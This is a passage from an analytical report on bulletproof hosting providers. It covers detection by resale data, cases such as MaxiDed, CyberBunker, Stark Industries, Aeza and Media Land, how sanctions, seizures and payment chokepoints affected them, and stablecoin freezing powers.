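Before MaxiDed's records became available, researchers had tried to detect resale from public data. Regional address registries publish Whois records of who holds each block of IP addresses. When a hosting company assigns part of a block to a reseller, it should add a record for that part. Alrwais, Liao and colleagues used these records in *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* to look for bad blocks inside respectable networks.

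Of 30,000 blacklisted addresses checked in July 2016, only 50 belonged to networks with a reputation as bulletproof, while about 80% were in blocks that a larger network had split off. Blocking the notorious networks would have missed almost all of these addresses, and blocking the larger networks would have cut off many innocent customers.

The team took 25 copies of the Whois records, ten days apart, between December 2015 and August 2016, and kept the smallest address blocks that hosted a reasonable number of websites. For each block it calculated 14 features, mostly from logs of domain name lookups. These included how quickly domains came and went, how long each address stayed in use and how much of the block was occupied. Bulletproof hosts tend to fill all the space they pay for, while their customers arrive and leave quickly. The team then trained a random forest, which combines the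 predictions of many decision trees, on 891 blocks that Spamhaus had linked to spammers and other criminals and 818 blocks from large hosting companies.

In tests on parts of the data it had not trained on, the program found 98% of the bad blocks, and only 1.5% of the blocks it flagged were clean. It did worse on harder cases, flagging only a third of the 21 blocks where the researchers had bought or tested servers from bulletproof hosts. Some of these misses may be correct, since one block belonged to Amazon and a single criminal customer does not make a whole block bad. The program also found only 55% of the blocks that Spamhaus had once linked to such hosts but had since archived. The team checked 20 flagged blocks by hand and found one mistake.

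Across all 25 copies, the program flagged 39,000 blocks in 3,200 networks, about 10% of the blocks it examined each time. It was slow, because blocks not flagged at the start took an average of 130 days to show enough activity to be flagged, while blocks that networks withdrew had lasted only 120 days on average. At one US company that frequently reshuffled its blocks, the program flagged 44 of about 7,000.

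The method also assumes that hosting companies keep their Whois records up to date. Researchers, including two who had worked on the detection method, tested this assumption using MaxiDed's records. They picked 22 reputable suppliers and looked up ten MaxiDed servers at each. Only 24% of the servers had any record of a customer below the hosting company, and none named MaxiDed. The other 76% would have escaped detection. Most merchants had no reseller agreement that a hosting company could have recorded, because they rented machines one at a time, like any other customer.

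### What the owner of the machine can see

Resale hides the end customer because each company in the chain deals only with its direct suppliers and customers. The hosting company knows the merchant, who may have given a real name and always paid on time. The merchant knows MaxiDed, which knows whatever contact details and country the customer chose to enter. Under a know-your-customer rule that applied only to the hosting company, the company would have identified the merchant, who might have passed every check.

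Abuse data does not reliably identify bulletproof resellers. Noroozian (2020), in *Evaluating Hosting Provider Security Through Abuse Data and the Creation of Metrics*, explains that abuse measures usually count a reseller's abuse against the larger company that owns the addresses, where it is hidden by the activity of legitimate customers. Slow responses to complaints do not identify the reseller either, because hosts like MaxiDed forward complaints and suspend servers much as lawful companies do.

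Becoming a reseller is easy. Alrwais and colleagues did so at two legitimate hosting companies within days, using an invented name and address and a working phone number. But a Russian bulletproof host asked how they had heard of it and why they couldn't speak Russian, then refunded their bitcoin because it suspected they were security researchers.

According to Intel 471's *A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge*, from August 2026, criminals now typically rent disposable virtual servers in legitimate clouds and rotate the servers' addresses to stay off blocklists.

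### CyberBunker, a host with its own building

CyberBunker followed the older model of bulletproof hosting, with its own site and address ranges. From 2013 it operated from a former NATO bunker in south-western Germany and offered to host anything except child pornography and material related to terrorism. About 600 police officers raided it in September 2019. They seized 200 servers and two petabytes of data, according to TELUS's *The internet is forever so is cybercrime infrastructure*.

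In *CyberBunker 2.0*, Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld (2021) reconstructed what an outsider could have seen while CyberBunker was running. They started with three online drug shops named in the indictment, looked up where those sites had been hosted, and used Spamhaus's archives to find the rest of CyberBunker's IP addresses. Between 2016 and 2019, 1,159 ordinary domain names pointed to those addresses, 372 of them to a single one.

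Old copies of the websites at 468 of these domains survived, and most look almost harmless. The largest groups were 152 blogs, filled with automatically generated text to attract visitors, and 112 parked domains with no real content. Only 33 were drug sites, and 37 were other shops, some of which sold fakes. The survey did not cover CyberBunker's most serious customers, because darknet markets do not use ordinary domain names. Police listed more than 6,000 darknet sites on one seized site alone, according to *Cyberbunker 2.0* (Lalji and Ullrich, 2020).

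Traffic data was more revealing. Kopp and colleagues had samples from a large internet provider and a large internet exchange for six weeks in June and July 2019. CyberBunker's network was scanning more than 88,000 blocks of 256 addresses for routers with a weakness in their remote login service. It also sent an unusual number of web packets of 200 to 300 bytes, which may have been commands to infected computers. The samples did not include the content of the traffic, so this is a guess.

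Kopp and colleagues checked routing data from June 2013 until the raid on CyberBunker and found that the host's three address ranges kept the same upstream providers throughout. Spamhaus had blocklisted the host for its links to spammers and criminals, but no upstream provider cut it off. One established way to spot bulletproof networks would therefore have missed CyberBunker, because it looks for frequent changes of upstream provider, on the theory that each provider drops the network once complaints pile up.

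The raid shut down the host's services but did not remove malware from the infected computers that relied on them. To pay their legal costs, the operators sold CyberBunker's IP addresses to a Dutch company, which let Lalji and Ullrich receive the incoming traffic for two weeks in April 2020, seven months after the raid. More than 7,000 addresses were still sending what looked like check-ins from infected machines, and one computer they followed checked in every 90 seconds. A less scrupulous buyer might have been able to send replies to those machines.

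A court in Trier sentenced all eight operators in December 2021, the main defendant to five years and nine months, according to SecurityWeek's *Germany Jails Operators of 'Cyberbunker' Darknet Hub*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the convictions in 2023, as crypto.news' *Cyberbunker leaders face prison as appeal falls flat* reports. Prosecutors also opened 227 cases against customers but had to drop most because they had no leads on who the customers were, according to Dissent (2021), in *Darknet operators of "cyber bunker" convicted and sentenced in Germany*. Police had the building, the servers and the operators, but the host had avoided learning who its customers were, so it had little information that could identify them.

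### Hosts that got caught

Both hosts are probably atypical. CyberBunker operated from a large, conspicuous building within reach of the German police. MaxiDed advertised on the open web and was far larger than its known competitors. At the end it offered 2,921 packages that allowed abuse, while the largest of five other resellers that Noroozian and colleagues compared it with offered 55. More careful hosts may keep fewer records, deal only with customers they trust and operate where police will not cooperate. MaxiDed's database also leaves out its live chats, where staff discussed the abuse they did not advertise, and any payments the operators kept off the books.

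The finding of low profits is the one least likely to hold for other bulletproof hosts. Alrwais and colleagues approached other hosts in 2015 and 2016 and found that a virtual server for running a botnet cost an average of $250 a month, about seven times MaxiDed's median for a virtual server that allowed abuse. One host quoted them $650 for a physical server with protection from Spamhaus. Hosts that can charge these prices may have much higher profit margins than MaxiDed, and a 9% rise in their costs might hardly affect them.

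## Tracing hosts after sanctions and seizures

Police raided MaxiDed and CyberBunker to close them, but many hosts that governments have pursued since 2025 have owners in Russia, so sanctions have often come first. Security companies have become good at spotting a sanctioned host under a new name, but have done much less to measure whether crime on these hosts fell.

### Recognising a renamed host

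A host can change its name in a day, but it usually wants to keep its IP addresses because its customers' servers are using them. Whois records show who holds each block of addresses. The RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, also keeps these records for autonomous system numbers, and archives list the earlier holders with dates. When many address blocks pass from a sanctioned company to one registered a few weeks earlier, the two companies are probably connected.

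Investigators can use routing data to check the registry. Networks constantly announce which IP address blocks they can reach, so an outsider can see which autonomous system is carrying a block and which upstream providers connect it, whoever the registered holder is.

Reused contact details can link companies that look separate. *One Step Ahead* (2025), a report by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, found the same Gmail address on the registry accounts of three companies that took over parts of the host Stark Industries. It traced the address to a Russian network operator, Dmitrii Miasnikov. The shared address is weak evidence on its own, because Miasnikov also has ties to a firm that sells help with RIPE registrations, and the three companies may have hired the same agent. The transfers are stronger evidence, since every IP block that the registry assigned directly to one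 of the three, UFO Hosting, had come from Stark.

Company registers can show who owns the new firm. The news site KrebsOnSecurity obtained the Dutch incorporation papers of WorkTitans, another of Stark's successors, which contained Youssef Zinad's email address. The sole shareholder was a company called Fezzy, and someone had used Fezzy's phone number to open a Facebook account in Zinad's name. The head of MIRhosting, a Dutch company that connected Stark to the internet, had once copied Zinad into emails as a member of his legal team.

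### Stark Industries and twelve days' warning

Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, set up Stark Industries in Britain two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Stark mostly resold the services of their other company, PQ.Hosting, and pro-Russian hackers used Stark for denial-of-service attacks. The EU sanctioned Stark and the brothers on 20 May 2025.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
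|---|---|
| 18 February | UFO Hosting registers as a company in Russia |
| 13 April | Most of the address blocks that Stark gives UFO Hosting change hands |
| 8 May | Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service reports a leaked EU list that includes the brothers |
| 13 May | A new Moldovan company, PQ Hosting Plus, gets a RIPE record, and holds Stark's autonomous system number by 16 May |
| 20 May | The EU sanctions Stark and the brothers |
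| 29 May | PQ.Hosting becomes the.hosting, and address blocks start moving to WorkTitans |
| 24 June | WorkTitans has its own autonomous system number |

The leak gave the brothers twelve days' notice of the sanctions, but it can't explain the transfers to UFO Hosting, which happened almost four weeks before it. Recorded Future thinks they may have expected sanctions by April. The EU also left gaps, as it criticised PQ.Hosting by name in its list without sanctioning it, and left out MIRhosting.

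GreyNoise, which runs sensors that log internet scanning, tracked the move from Stark's old network to WorkTitans' network. In the months it analysed, the old network was busiest between 18 August and 15 September, three months after the sanctions. Its activity dropped sharply in the week of 20 October and had almost stopped by 10 November, while WorkTitans' network took over with nearly the same scanning behaviour. Of the 35 VPN services GreyNoise had identified on the old network, 24 also appeared on the new one, along with nine new services. About a third of the original services therefore seem to have dropped out, at least for a while.

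The Dutch financial crime agency stopped much of this a year after the sanctions. On 18 May 2026 it arrested Zinad and Andrey Nesterenko, who runs MIRhosting, and seized more than 800 servers (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). Customers learned that their data was gone. The two men face charges of making economic resources available to sanctioned entities. Nesterenko denies evading sanctions and says the hardware and customers had passed to WorkTitans before the EU imposed them. The address blocks began moving nine days after the sanctions, although servers and contracts may have changed hands on other dates.

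The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that pro-Russian attackers had used WorkTitans and MIRhosting more than any other networks against Danish government bodies in the week of Denmark's November 2025 local elections. MIRhosting replied that it saw no unusual traffic that week and had received no complaints.

### Aeza's front companies

Aeza Group, a host in St Petersburg, was still operating when the United States sanctioned it on 1 July 2025, although Russian authorities had arrested two of its owners in April over a drug market that the company hosted. The US Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* listed the company, its British branch, two Russian subsidiaries and four leaders. The sanctions also applied automatically to any company at least half owned by sanctioned people, so a useful front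 company would need an owner who wasn't on the list.

Recorded Future (2025), in a report on the German network company aurologic, dates the first replacement to 1 July, the day of the sanctions. A Serbian company, Smart Digital Ideas, got a RIPE record at 20:40 UTC, and Aeza began moving its US addresses there within 24 hours of the sanctions. A British company, Hypercore, appeared on 3 July and received 256 of the addresses from Smart Digital Ideas the next day. On 7 July Smart Digital Ideas got its own autonomous system number, which required a sponsor. Aeza's sanctioned British branch was the sponsor, so anyone who looked up the number could see the connection.

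Hypercore got its own network number on 10 July, and Silent Push, another security company, detected Aeza's address ranges moving to Hypercore on 20 July. By then the new network had more than 2,100 addresses. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore on 19 November, and the United States also sanctioned the Serbian company, an Uzbek one and Aeza's new director. The governments took four and a half months to list the fronts, each of which Aeza had set up in hours or days.

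No known leak preceded the Aeza sanctions, yet Aeza moved its IP addresses about as easily as Stark did. Advance warning probably matters more for moving money and hardware than for moving addresses.

Aeza also kept its network connections. In August 2024 a British provider, DataCamp, had dropped it after researchers linked it to a Russian disinformation campaign, and Aeza had switched to aurologic. In November 2025 aurologic was still carrying about half of the address blocks of Aeza's British branch. Aurologic's chief executive argued that Aeza Group was not a contractual customer, that there was little abuse and that aurologic was complying with German law.

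Recorded Future has good evidence that Aeza stayed in business, but much less evidence of how much crime it hosted after July 2025. It reports that Aeza's British branch had 7.5% of the main control servers of DDoSia, a pro-Russian attack network, but that figure covers July 2024 to July 2025, almost entirely before the sanctions. It also found malware connecting to Aeza's network during 2025, but did not compare the months before and after the sanctions.

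### Zservers and Media Land

The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian bulletproof host, on 11 February 2025. The UK government's *New UK sanctions target Russian cybercrime network* lists the company, its British front XHOST and six employees. The next day, Amsterdam police seized 127 of the company's servers, according to Security Affairs' *Dutch Police shut down bulletproof hosting provider Zservers and seized 127 servers*. Police had been investigating for over a year, so the sanctions did not prompt the raid.

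The police described the host as dismantled, but nobody seems to have published a trace of where its customers went. Its closure is therefore poor evidence for the British government's claim that targeting such a host can disrupt hundreds or thousands of criminals at once.

Media Land kept its servers after it was sanctioned on 19 November 2025. The sanctions also covered its director, Alexander Volosovik, and several associates, and the US list included three affiliated companies. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes just made life harder for bulletproof hosting providers* quotes Zach Edwards of Silent Push, who expected the host to stay online until the two networks that carried its traffic, a Russian one and the British RETN Limited, cut it off.

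The service ran until late April 2026, when a customer complained on a criminal forum that it had been down for days. Intel 471 then found a Russian court record, dated 30 April, of Volosovik's appeal against house arrest in a case about illegal payment instruments. The forum banned him. The most serious interruption to the service therefore seems to have come from a Russian prosecution, five months after the sanctions and with no known connection to them.

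This is the only case here in which someone tracked a list of customer sites. Volosovik sold "fast flux" hosting, in which a domain name points to a constantly changing set of addresses, so blocking any one address achieves little. In June, Intel 471 rechecked 2,240 customer domains that had been active before the outage.

| Status in June 2026 | Domains | Share of the original 2,240 |
|---|---|---|
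| Still on known Media Land infrastructure | 1,156 | 52% |
| Active somewhere else | 283 | 13% |
| No longer active | 801 | 36% |

Intel 471 calls the disruption partially effective, but its analysis had no comparison group. Criminal domains often last only days or weeks, as the Storm botnet's did, so a third of them might have gone offline within two months even without the disruption. On the other hand, sites still using the old infrastructure may have been running on settings that nobody maintained.

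Of the 283 domains that moved, 84 went to Cloudflare, a large American content delivery network. This is partly what US officials want, since CISA hopes to push criminals towards legitimate providers that answer complaints and police requests, according to The Record. Former associates also competed for the customers. Someone who had reportedly resold Volosovik's service opened a similar one after the outage, and another probable associate had started one in late March, before the outage.

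In July 2026 the EU sanctioned Volosovik and Media Land, and US prosecutors unsealed a 2024 indictment that attributes $62 million in losses to him and two colleagues. By then his service had lost its standing on the forum.

### Seizures of servers and domains

TechRadar identifies the host that Dutch police raided in November 2025 as CrazyRDP and reports that it sold accounts without identity checks or logs. The host had come up in more than 80 investigations since 2022, according to *Dutch police takes down bulletproof hosting hub linked to 80+ cybercrime cases* (Paganini, 2025). Police had made no arrests at the time of the announcement. They hoped to identify operators and users from the servers, which is harder when a host has kept no logs.

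A smaller Dutch seizure yielded more information about customers. *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that on 27 October 2026 police took about 50 servers from a data centre in the province of Limburg and obtained data on more than 3,000 customers of a host that police did not name. Police say they are now looking for those customers. German prosecutors had dropped most of their cases against CyberBunker's customers for lack of leads, so this data could be more useful than the hardware. Its usefulness depends on how many customers gave real details or made payments that police can trace.

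On the same day, the FBI announced that it had seized the domain of Virtualine, a host that also traded as Secury, Lanedo and several other names. Dutch authorities helped the FBI, but a link between the two cases is unconfirmed. According to the US Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), Virtualine advertised in March 2026 that if police asked about a customer, it would move the customer's servers to another shell company and switch them back on.

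Seizing the domain took down the website where Virtualine sold its services, but not its servers. Prosecutors said Virtualine was still hosting a site with abusive images of children on the day the seizure was announced. They charged nobody and did not identify the operators, according to Martin (2026) in *FBI seizes 'bulletproof' hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*.

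On 2 July 2026, the FBI seized hundreds of domains belonging to a different service, NetNut. NetNut, owned by an Israeli company listed on Nasdaq, is a residential proxy network that rents out the internet connections of home devices such as TV boxes, so that a customer's traffic appears to come from an ordinary household. Security companies had linked it to Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices. The owner had disputed that NetNut was a botnet.

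KrebsOnSecurity's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026) quotes the founder of a proxy-tracking firm, who said NetNut itself became much more popular after Google took legal action against its biggest competitor, IPIDEA, earlier in the year. On the day of the July operation against NetNut, Google estimated that the company's pool had shrunk by millions of devices, but there is no later count of how many came back. Google also warned that IPIDEA had kept going by buying capacity from other networks and reselling it. A proxy company that loses its botnet can thus become a reseller, much as MaxiDed was.

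### Control servers before and after

Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* ranks the 20 networks on which Spamhaus found the most new botnet control servers in each half-year. It covers four of these hosts. When a host is outside the top 20, Spamhaus found no more new servers on it than on the 20th-ranked network.

| Host | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 | Main action in this period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
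| Stark Industries | Under 184 | Under 212 | 931 | EU sanctions, May 2025; seizure, May 2026 |
| Aeza | Under 184 | 214 | 204 | US sanctions, July 2025 |
| CrazyRDP (as cheapy.host) | 297 | 279 | Under 155 | Seizure, November 2025 |
| Virtualine | 208 (its offshoot Railnet only) | 511 | 382 | None until October 2026 |
| All networks | 17,258 | 21,425 | 14,952 | |

Spamhaus's count for Stark more than quadrupled in early 2026, after the sanctions, while the total for all networks fell by 30%. Stark ranked second, behind DigitalOcean, a big American cloud company. Stark's old network was nearly empty by then, so Spamhaus was presumably counting its successors under the old name.

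A half-yearly total can't isolate the effect of the May 2026 seizure. Spamhaus also ranks networks by control servers that are still active, and Stark was not in that top 20, even though the last-placed network had only 14. The raid may have removed many of Stark's 931 servers, or the servers may have been short-lived.

In the six months after the US sanctions, Aeza entered Spamhaus's top 20 for the first time since late 2023. Its server count fell by 5% in the following six months, much less than the total did. Neither change suggests that the sanctions worked, although Spamhaus does not say whether it counts Hypercore's servers as Aeza's.

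CrazyRDP is the best evidence that seizure works. Spamhaus's count for the host fell 6% in the second half of 2025, but CrazyRDP was open for only about four and a half of those six months. Its monthly rate had therefore risen from about 50 to about 63 before the raid. Afterward, CrazyRDP dropped out of the ranking, and Spamhaus now calls it defunct.

However, the raid explains little of the fall in the total. Even if all 279 of CrazyRDP's control servers disappeared without replacement, they would account for only 4% of the drop of 6,473. Servers in China account for 30% of the drop. Virtualine's count fell by a quarter in the same period, although no government had yet announced action against it.

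Spamhaus had predicted that pressure on hosts would move botnet controllers around rather than bring a lasting decline. The number of controllers then fell to about its early 2024 level. Half a year is too short to show that the decline will last, and the data can't show how much of it enforcement caused.

### Do sanctions raise costs and scare off suppliers?

Paul Foster, the head of Britain's cybercrime unit, argues in the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* that sanctions make it harder for criminals to plan attacks and profit from them. Officials do not claim that sanctions take a host offline. Allan Liska of Recorded Future told CyberScoop much the same about Media Land. Three months earlier, Recorded Future had judged the EU's sanctions against Stark "largely ineffective".

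The argument depends heavily on suppliers. The US Treasury can fine an American company for dealing with a sanctioned host even if the company did not know who the customer was, which gives American companies a reason to check. Foreign banks and suppliers that deal with a sanctioned host risk being sanctioned themselves.

The suppliers whose decisions are public did not respond to sanctions in this way. DataCamp dropped Aeza after researchers exposed the disinformation campaign, almost a year before the US sanctioned Aeza. MIRhosting paused its service to WorkTitans only after police arrested its founder, a year after the EU sanctioned Stark. Aurologic was still carrying Aeza four months after the US sanctions and nearly two months after the British ones. These examples may be unrepresentative, because routing data would not show a bank quietly closing an account or a data centre turning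 a host away.

Evidence on costs is even thinner. MaxiDed's records suggest that a small rise in costs could wipe out a cheap host's profit, but none of the sanctioned hosts' accounts are public. Prices would be an indirect sign. The former Media Land reseller advertised better uptime at the same price as earlier services, $80 for a domain, which does not suggest a shortage, but this is a single advertisement. Another established host, ccweb, stopped selling openly at about the time of the Aeza sanctions. This makes it harder for new customers to find, but Intel 471 could not confirm that enforcement was the reason.

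After a year, the sanctions on Stark had one clear effect, which was to give Dutch investigators an offence with which to charge the people who kept the business running. It is difficult to prove that a hosting company knowingly helped its customers commit crimes, as Nesterenko's denials suggest, but supplying a sanctioned company is itself an offence. This only works where the supplier's own government has adopted the sanctions. In November 2025, for example, the German company aurologic was carrying a host that the United States and Britain had sanctioned.

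Recorded Future would also put pressure on the RIPE NCC, because both Aeza and Stark relied on its records to move their addresses. Although this registry serves a whole region and so looks more like a chokepoint than any hosting company does, Aeza had another source of addresses. Its British branch and both its early front companies had also used addresses from a block belonging to an Iranian government research body, so they could still have borrowed addresses if the registry had refused the transfers.

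## Cutting off payment: card banks and stablecoins

Sanctions are meant to cut a host off from its bank as well as its network providers, but outsiders rarely see a bank close an account. The best evidence on payment comes from the online shops that spammers advertised around 2010. These shops sold pills, replica watches and pirated software, mostly to people in Western countries who paid by card. Researchers could buy something from a shop to find out which bank took the money.

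### How a card payment reaches the seller

The buyer has a card from an issuing bank, the shop has an account at an acquiring bank, and a network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two banks. When the buyer enters a card number, the shop sends it with the price to the acquiring bank, which asks the issuing bank, through the network, to authorise the payment. The issuing bank then sets the money aside. A second message, usually within a day or so, settles the payment by moving the money to the acquiring bank, which credits the shop. These messages include an identification number for the acquiring bank, so a buyer whose card issuer cooperates can learn which bank serves the shop.

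An acquiring bank takes a risk on every shop it serves. Cardholders can dispute a charge many months later, and if the shop has disappeared by then, the bank bears the cost. The card network can also fine the bank for serving illegal sellers. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains that many banks therefore refuse online pharmacies, and that the rest charge them high fees. An ordinary shop might pay less than 2% of its takings in fees, while a high-risk seller might pay 10% or more, plus up to $2 per transaction.

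Banks also commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A seller taking $500,000 a month under a 180-day holdback would have about $300,000 held at its bank. It could lose all of that if the bank closed the account over a crime, whereas a spammer who loses a domain name loses a few dollars.

### Three banks and 95% of the goods

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues investigated which of a spam seller's suppliers was hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites and grouped the shops by the content of their pages. They found 45 sales programmes behind 69,002 domain names. A programme designs the shops, takes payments, arranges delivery and pays spammers a commission, typically 30–50%, on the sales they bring in.

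They then attempted 120 purchases, using a new prepaid Visa card for each. They limited these to goods they could lawfully buy, such as herbal remedies and software for which they already held a licence. Of the 120 attempts, 76 were authorised and 56 settled, and 49 of those 56 orders arrived.

The 76 payments went through only 13 banks. When Levchenko and colleagues weighted each programme by the amount of spam advertising it, three banks handled payment for more than 95% of the goods: Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, DnB Nord in Latvia and a national bank in St Kitts and Nevis.

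| Supplier | Largest one's share | Alternatives in 2010 | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | Almost 40% of the domains (NauNet, Russia) | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 a name in bulk |
| Web host | Over 10% of the web servers (Evolva, Romania) | Thousands of hosting companies, millions of hacked machines | From $30 a month, on demand |
| Acquiring bank | Over 60% of the payments (Azerigazbank) | Thousands of banks, few of them willing | Setup fees, a holdback and at least five days |

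The 95% figure depends on a few big programmes. Two of them, RX-Promotion and Mailien, used Azerigazbank and accounted for nearly half of the spam. The researchers also assumed that every site in a programme used the same bank. Their purchases confirmed this, with two exceptions.

Heavy use of a few banks does not prove that sellers had no alternative. MaxiDed's merchants, for example, bought most of their servers from a few hosting companies but could have used many others. The better evidence that few banks would take the sellers comes from the four months after the study, when the team kept ordering. Many programmes changed banks, but nearly all moved to another bank on the original list. The only new one was Bank Standard, also in Azerbaijan, which took on RX-Promotion, Mailien and a third large programme, GlavMed, in late January 2011.

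Levchenko and colleagues doubted that anyone could persuade the acquiring banks to drop these customers quickly, partly because the sales may have been legal where the banks were located. They suggested that the buyers' banks in the US refuse certain types of online payment to any acquiring bank on a blacklist, which researchers could update with a few undercover purchases. US card issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way. The pressure that followed came from trademark owners and the card networks instead.

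### What complaints did to the sellers

In June 2011 Visa put online pharmacies in its high-risk class, raised its fines, and required banks signing up new high-risk internet sellers to have $100 million in equity. Trademark owners had also agreed on a complaints procedure with the payment companies and the White House. Under it, a brand owner buys a fake from a website and sends the evidence to the card network, which traces the payment to an acquiring bank and tells the bank to deal with its customer or face a fine.

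McCoy and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Levchenko's study, made 676 attempts to buy from 25 drug programmes and 15 pirated software programmes over two years. That total includes the drug and software orders from Levchenko's study. Of the 676 attempts, 429 succeeded, with payments going through 30 banks. The team also obtained the dates and targeted accounts of about 170 complaints.

Accounts usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. PharmCash, a mid-sized drug programme, held accounts at banks in Mauritius and Georgia when complaints arrived in mid-November 2011. Both accounts were gone within two months, and PharmCash opened a new one at each bank. After more complaints, those accounts disappeared too, and the programme moved to two Chinese banks.

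The team then looked at every account that had stopped taking payments and checked where the seller's next successful sale went.

| Seller's next sale | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further sale to the researchers | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly made sellers leave their banks, but they had much less effect on whether sellers could keep taking cards. Of the accounts with a complaint, 21% had no successful sale afterwards, compared with 18% of those without one. The two markets differed, though the numbers are small. Among software sellers, 6 of 16 accounts with a complaint had no successful sale afterwards, compared with 8 of 44 without one. Among drug sellers, the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so complaints did not seem to stop them.

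These percentages don't include the time and money a seller loses by changing banks. McCoy and colleagues estimate that finding a new bank takes weeks, and that the seller probably forfeits a holdback that in many cases exceeds $1 million. They don't give an average recovery time because they ordered from each programme about once a month. Some orders may have failed because the seller had spotted the researchers, which would make the complaints look more effective than they were.

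The software campaign worked better because it was persistent. One large software company pursued every programme it could find and then each new account the programmes opened, so any bank that took them on could expect trouble within weeks. In late November 2011, the programme OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," a member wrote on a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later, someone reported on the same forum that all the programmes had closed.

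It helped that Latvijas Krajbanka, one of the four banks that had served most of the software sellers, collapsed in the same month for reasons unrelated to spam. Two programmes kept their existing accounts by removing the complaining company's products and continuing to sell everyone else's, because only a brand's owner has standing to complain about it.

Some drug sellers replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent to avoid trademark complaints, and many began to disguise their sales. In 2010 almost 90% of drug payments carried the correct category code, but within two years about 70% were coded as cosmetics, groceries or something else. One programme selling software took payments through a Spanish car rental agency's account. Banks can close such accounts as soon as anyone points out the false description, so they do not last long.

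Sellers also began to check their customers. Fourteen drug programmes telephoned buyers to confirm an order, and a few asked for a scan of a driving licence or a credit card. These checks made undercover purchases harder, but genuine customers disliked them too. One spammer complained on a forum that only about 10% of his orders were going through after his programme introduced photo ID. This is only one man's account, but it suggests how much trade a business can lose by imposing an unwelcome identity check.

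McCoy and colleagues measured accounts and sellers, but not sales or spam. Their conclusion that payment was a fragile resource is well supported for pirated software, where a single determined complainant could cover the whole market. For drugs, which had more programmes and more money, the evidence shows only higher costs and hurried moves from bank to bank.

### Customers who do not need a card

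The pill shops depended on cards because their customers paid with them. Cards brought in over 95% of the revenue of one large online pharmacy that McCoy and others had studied earlier. Software sellers tried PayPal and bitcoin instead, but this apparently did not work, since few people who wanted a cheap copy of Photoshop would open a bitcoin wallet to buy it.

Criminals who rent servers are more patient customers than pill buyers. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that pressure on the payment accounts of booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, could limit their operators and make accepting payments riskier. But booter customers are often teenagers with PayPal accounts, who are more like pill buyers than ransomware gangs. MaxiDed, which had more committed customers, added cryptocurrencies after losing payment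 services, and by the end no single payment company could stop its sales.

Cryptocurrency lets people pay without an acquiring bank, but stablecoins, which are crypto tokens pegged to a currency, bring a company back into the payment chain. Someone who wants a token with a stable dollar value has to trust its issuer, and most issuers can freeze tokens.

### How an issuer freezes a balance

The two largest stablecoins are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. Each is a blockchain program that records how many tokens every address holds. The program includes a blacklist that only the issuer can edit (Daodu, 2026, *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*). Once the issuer adds an address, the program rejects any attempt to send that issuer's tokens from it, but other tokens at the address can still be moved.

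Tether can freeze an address with one entry in the public record. On 9 November 2026 it froze five addresses holding 24.35 million USDT, and all five entries appeared in the same Ethereum block, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026). Tether can also destroy the tokens at a frozen address and issue new ones to a victim or a government.

A stablecoin issuer can freeze coins in an unhosted wallet, one whose owner holds the keys with no exchange or bank in between. The issuer needs only the wallet's address and, unlike a bank, often doesn't know who the owner is.

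Courts, police forces and sanctions offices can order or request a freeze, and issuers differ in how readily they comply. According to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a company blog and not a strong source, Circle acts only on a court order, a regulator's demand or a sanctions listing, while Tether often acts on a police request alone. The blog reports that Tether froze $544 million in February 2026, within hours of Turkish authorities sending information about an illegal gambling business. This difference may have narrowed since. In October, Circle froze stolen funds within about 40 minutes, faster than most courts could issue an order, and said it had cooperated with law enforcement.

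The amounts frozen have grown quickly. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, counted 4,163 addresses that Tether blacklisted during 2025, holding about $1.26 billion. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* (2026), by EMM Legal, a law firm that helps people contest freezes, reports 4,858 addresses and over $2.24 billion for a later 12-month period. That averages about $460,000 an address, but a few large cases dominate the total. In April 2026 Tether worked with the US sanctions office to freeze $344 million at just two addresses, bringing its all-time total to $4.4 billion, according to FXStreet (2026). Circle had frozen only $109 million by March, according to BlockEden.xyz.

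Some of this money goes to the authorities. ForkLog reports that Tether helped US investigators in North Carolina seize nearly $61 million from a "pig butchering" operation, in which fraudsters befriend victims online and talk them into fake investments.

### What the GENIUS Act requires

In the United States, the GENIUS Act will require stablecoin issuers to be able to seize, freeze or destroy tokens, and to do so when a court or federal agency issues a lawful order that identifies the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision. The Act was signed in July 2025 and takes effect by January 2027. American exchanges will be allowed to offer coins from foreign issuers, such as El Salvador-based Tether, only if those issuers are able and willing to obey such orders. The Act also brings stablecoin issuers under the same anti-money-laundering law as banks. They must run a sanctions programme,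 monitor and report suspicious transactions, and be able to block or reject illegal ones.

The Act also requires issuers to identify their account holders. But most people who hold a stablecoin have no account with the issuer, because they bought the coin on an exchange or received it from someone else. Issuers must therefore be able to freeze coins held by many people they are not required to identify.

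### Huione and its successors

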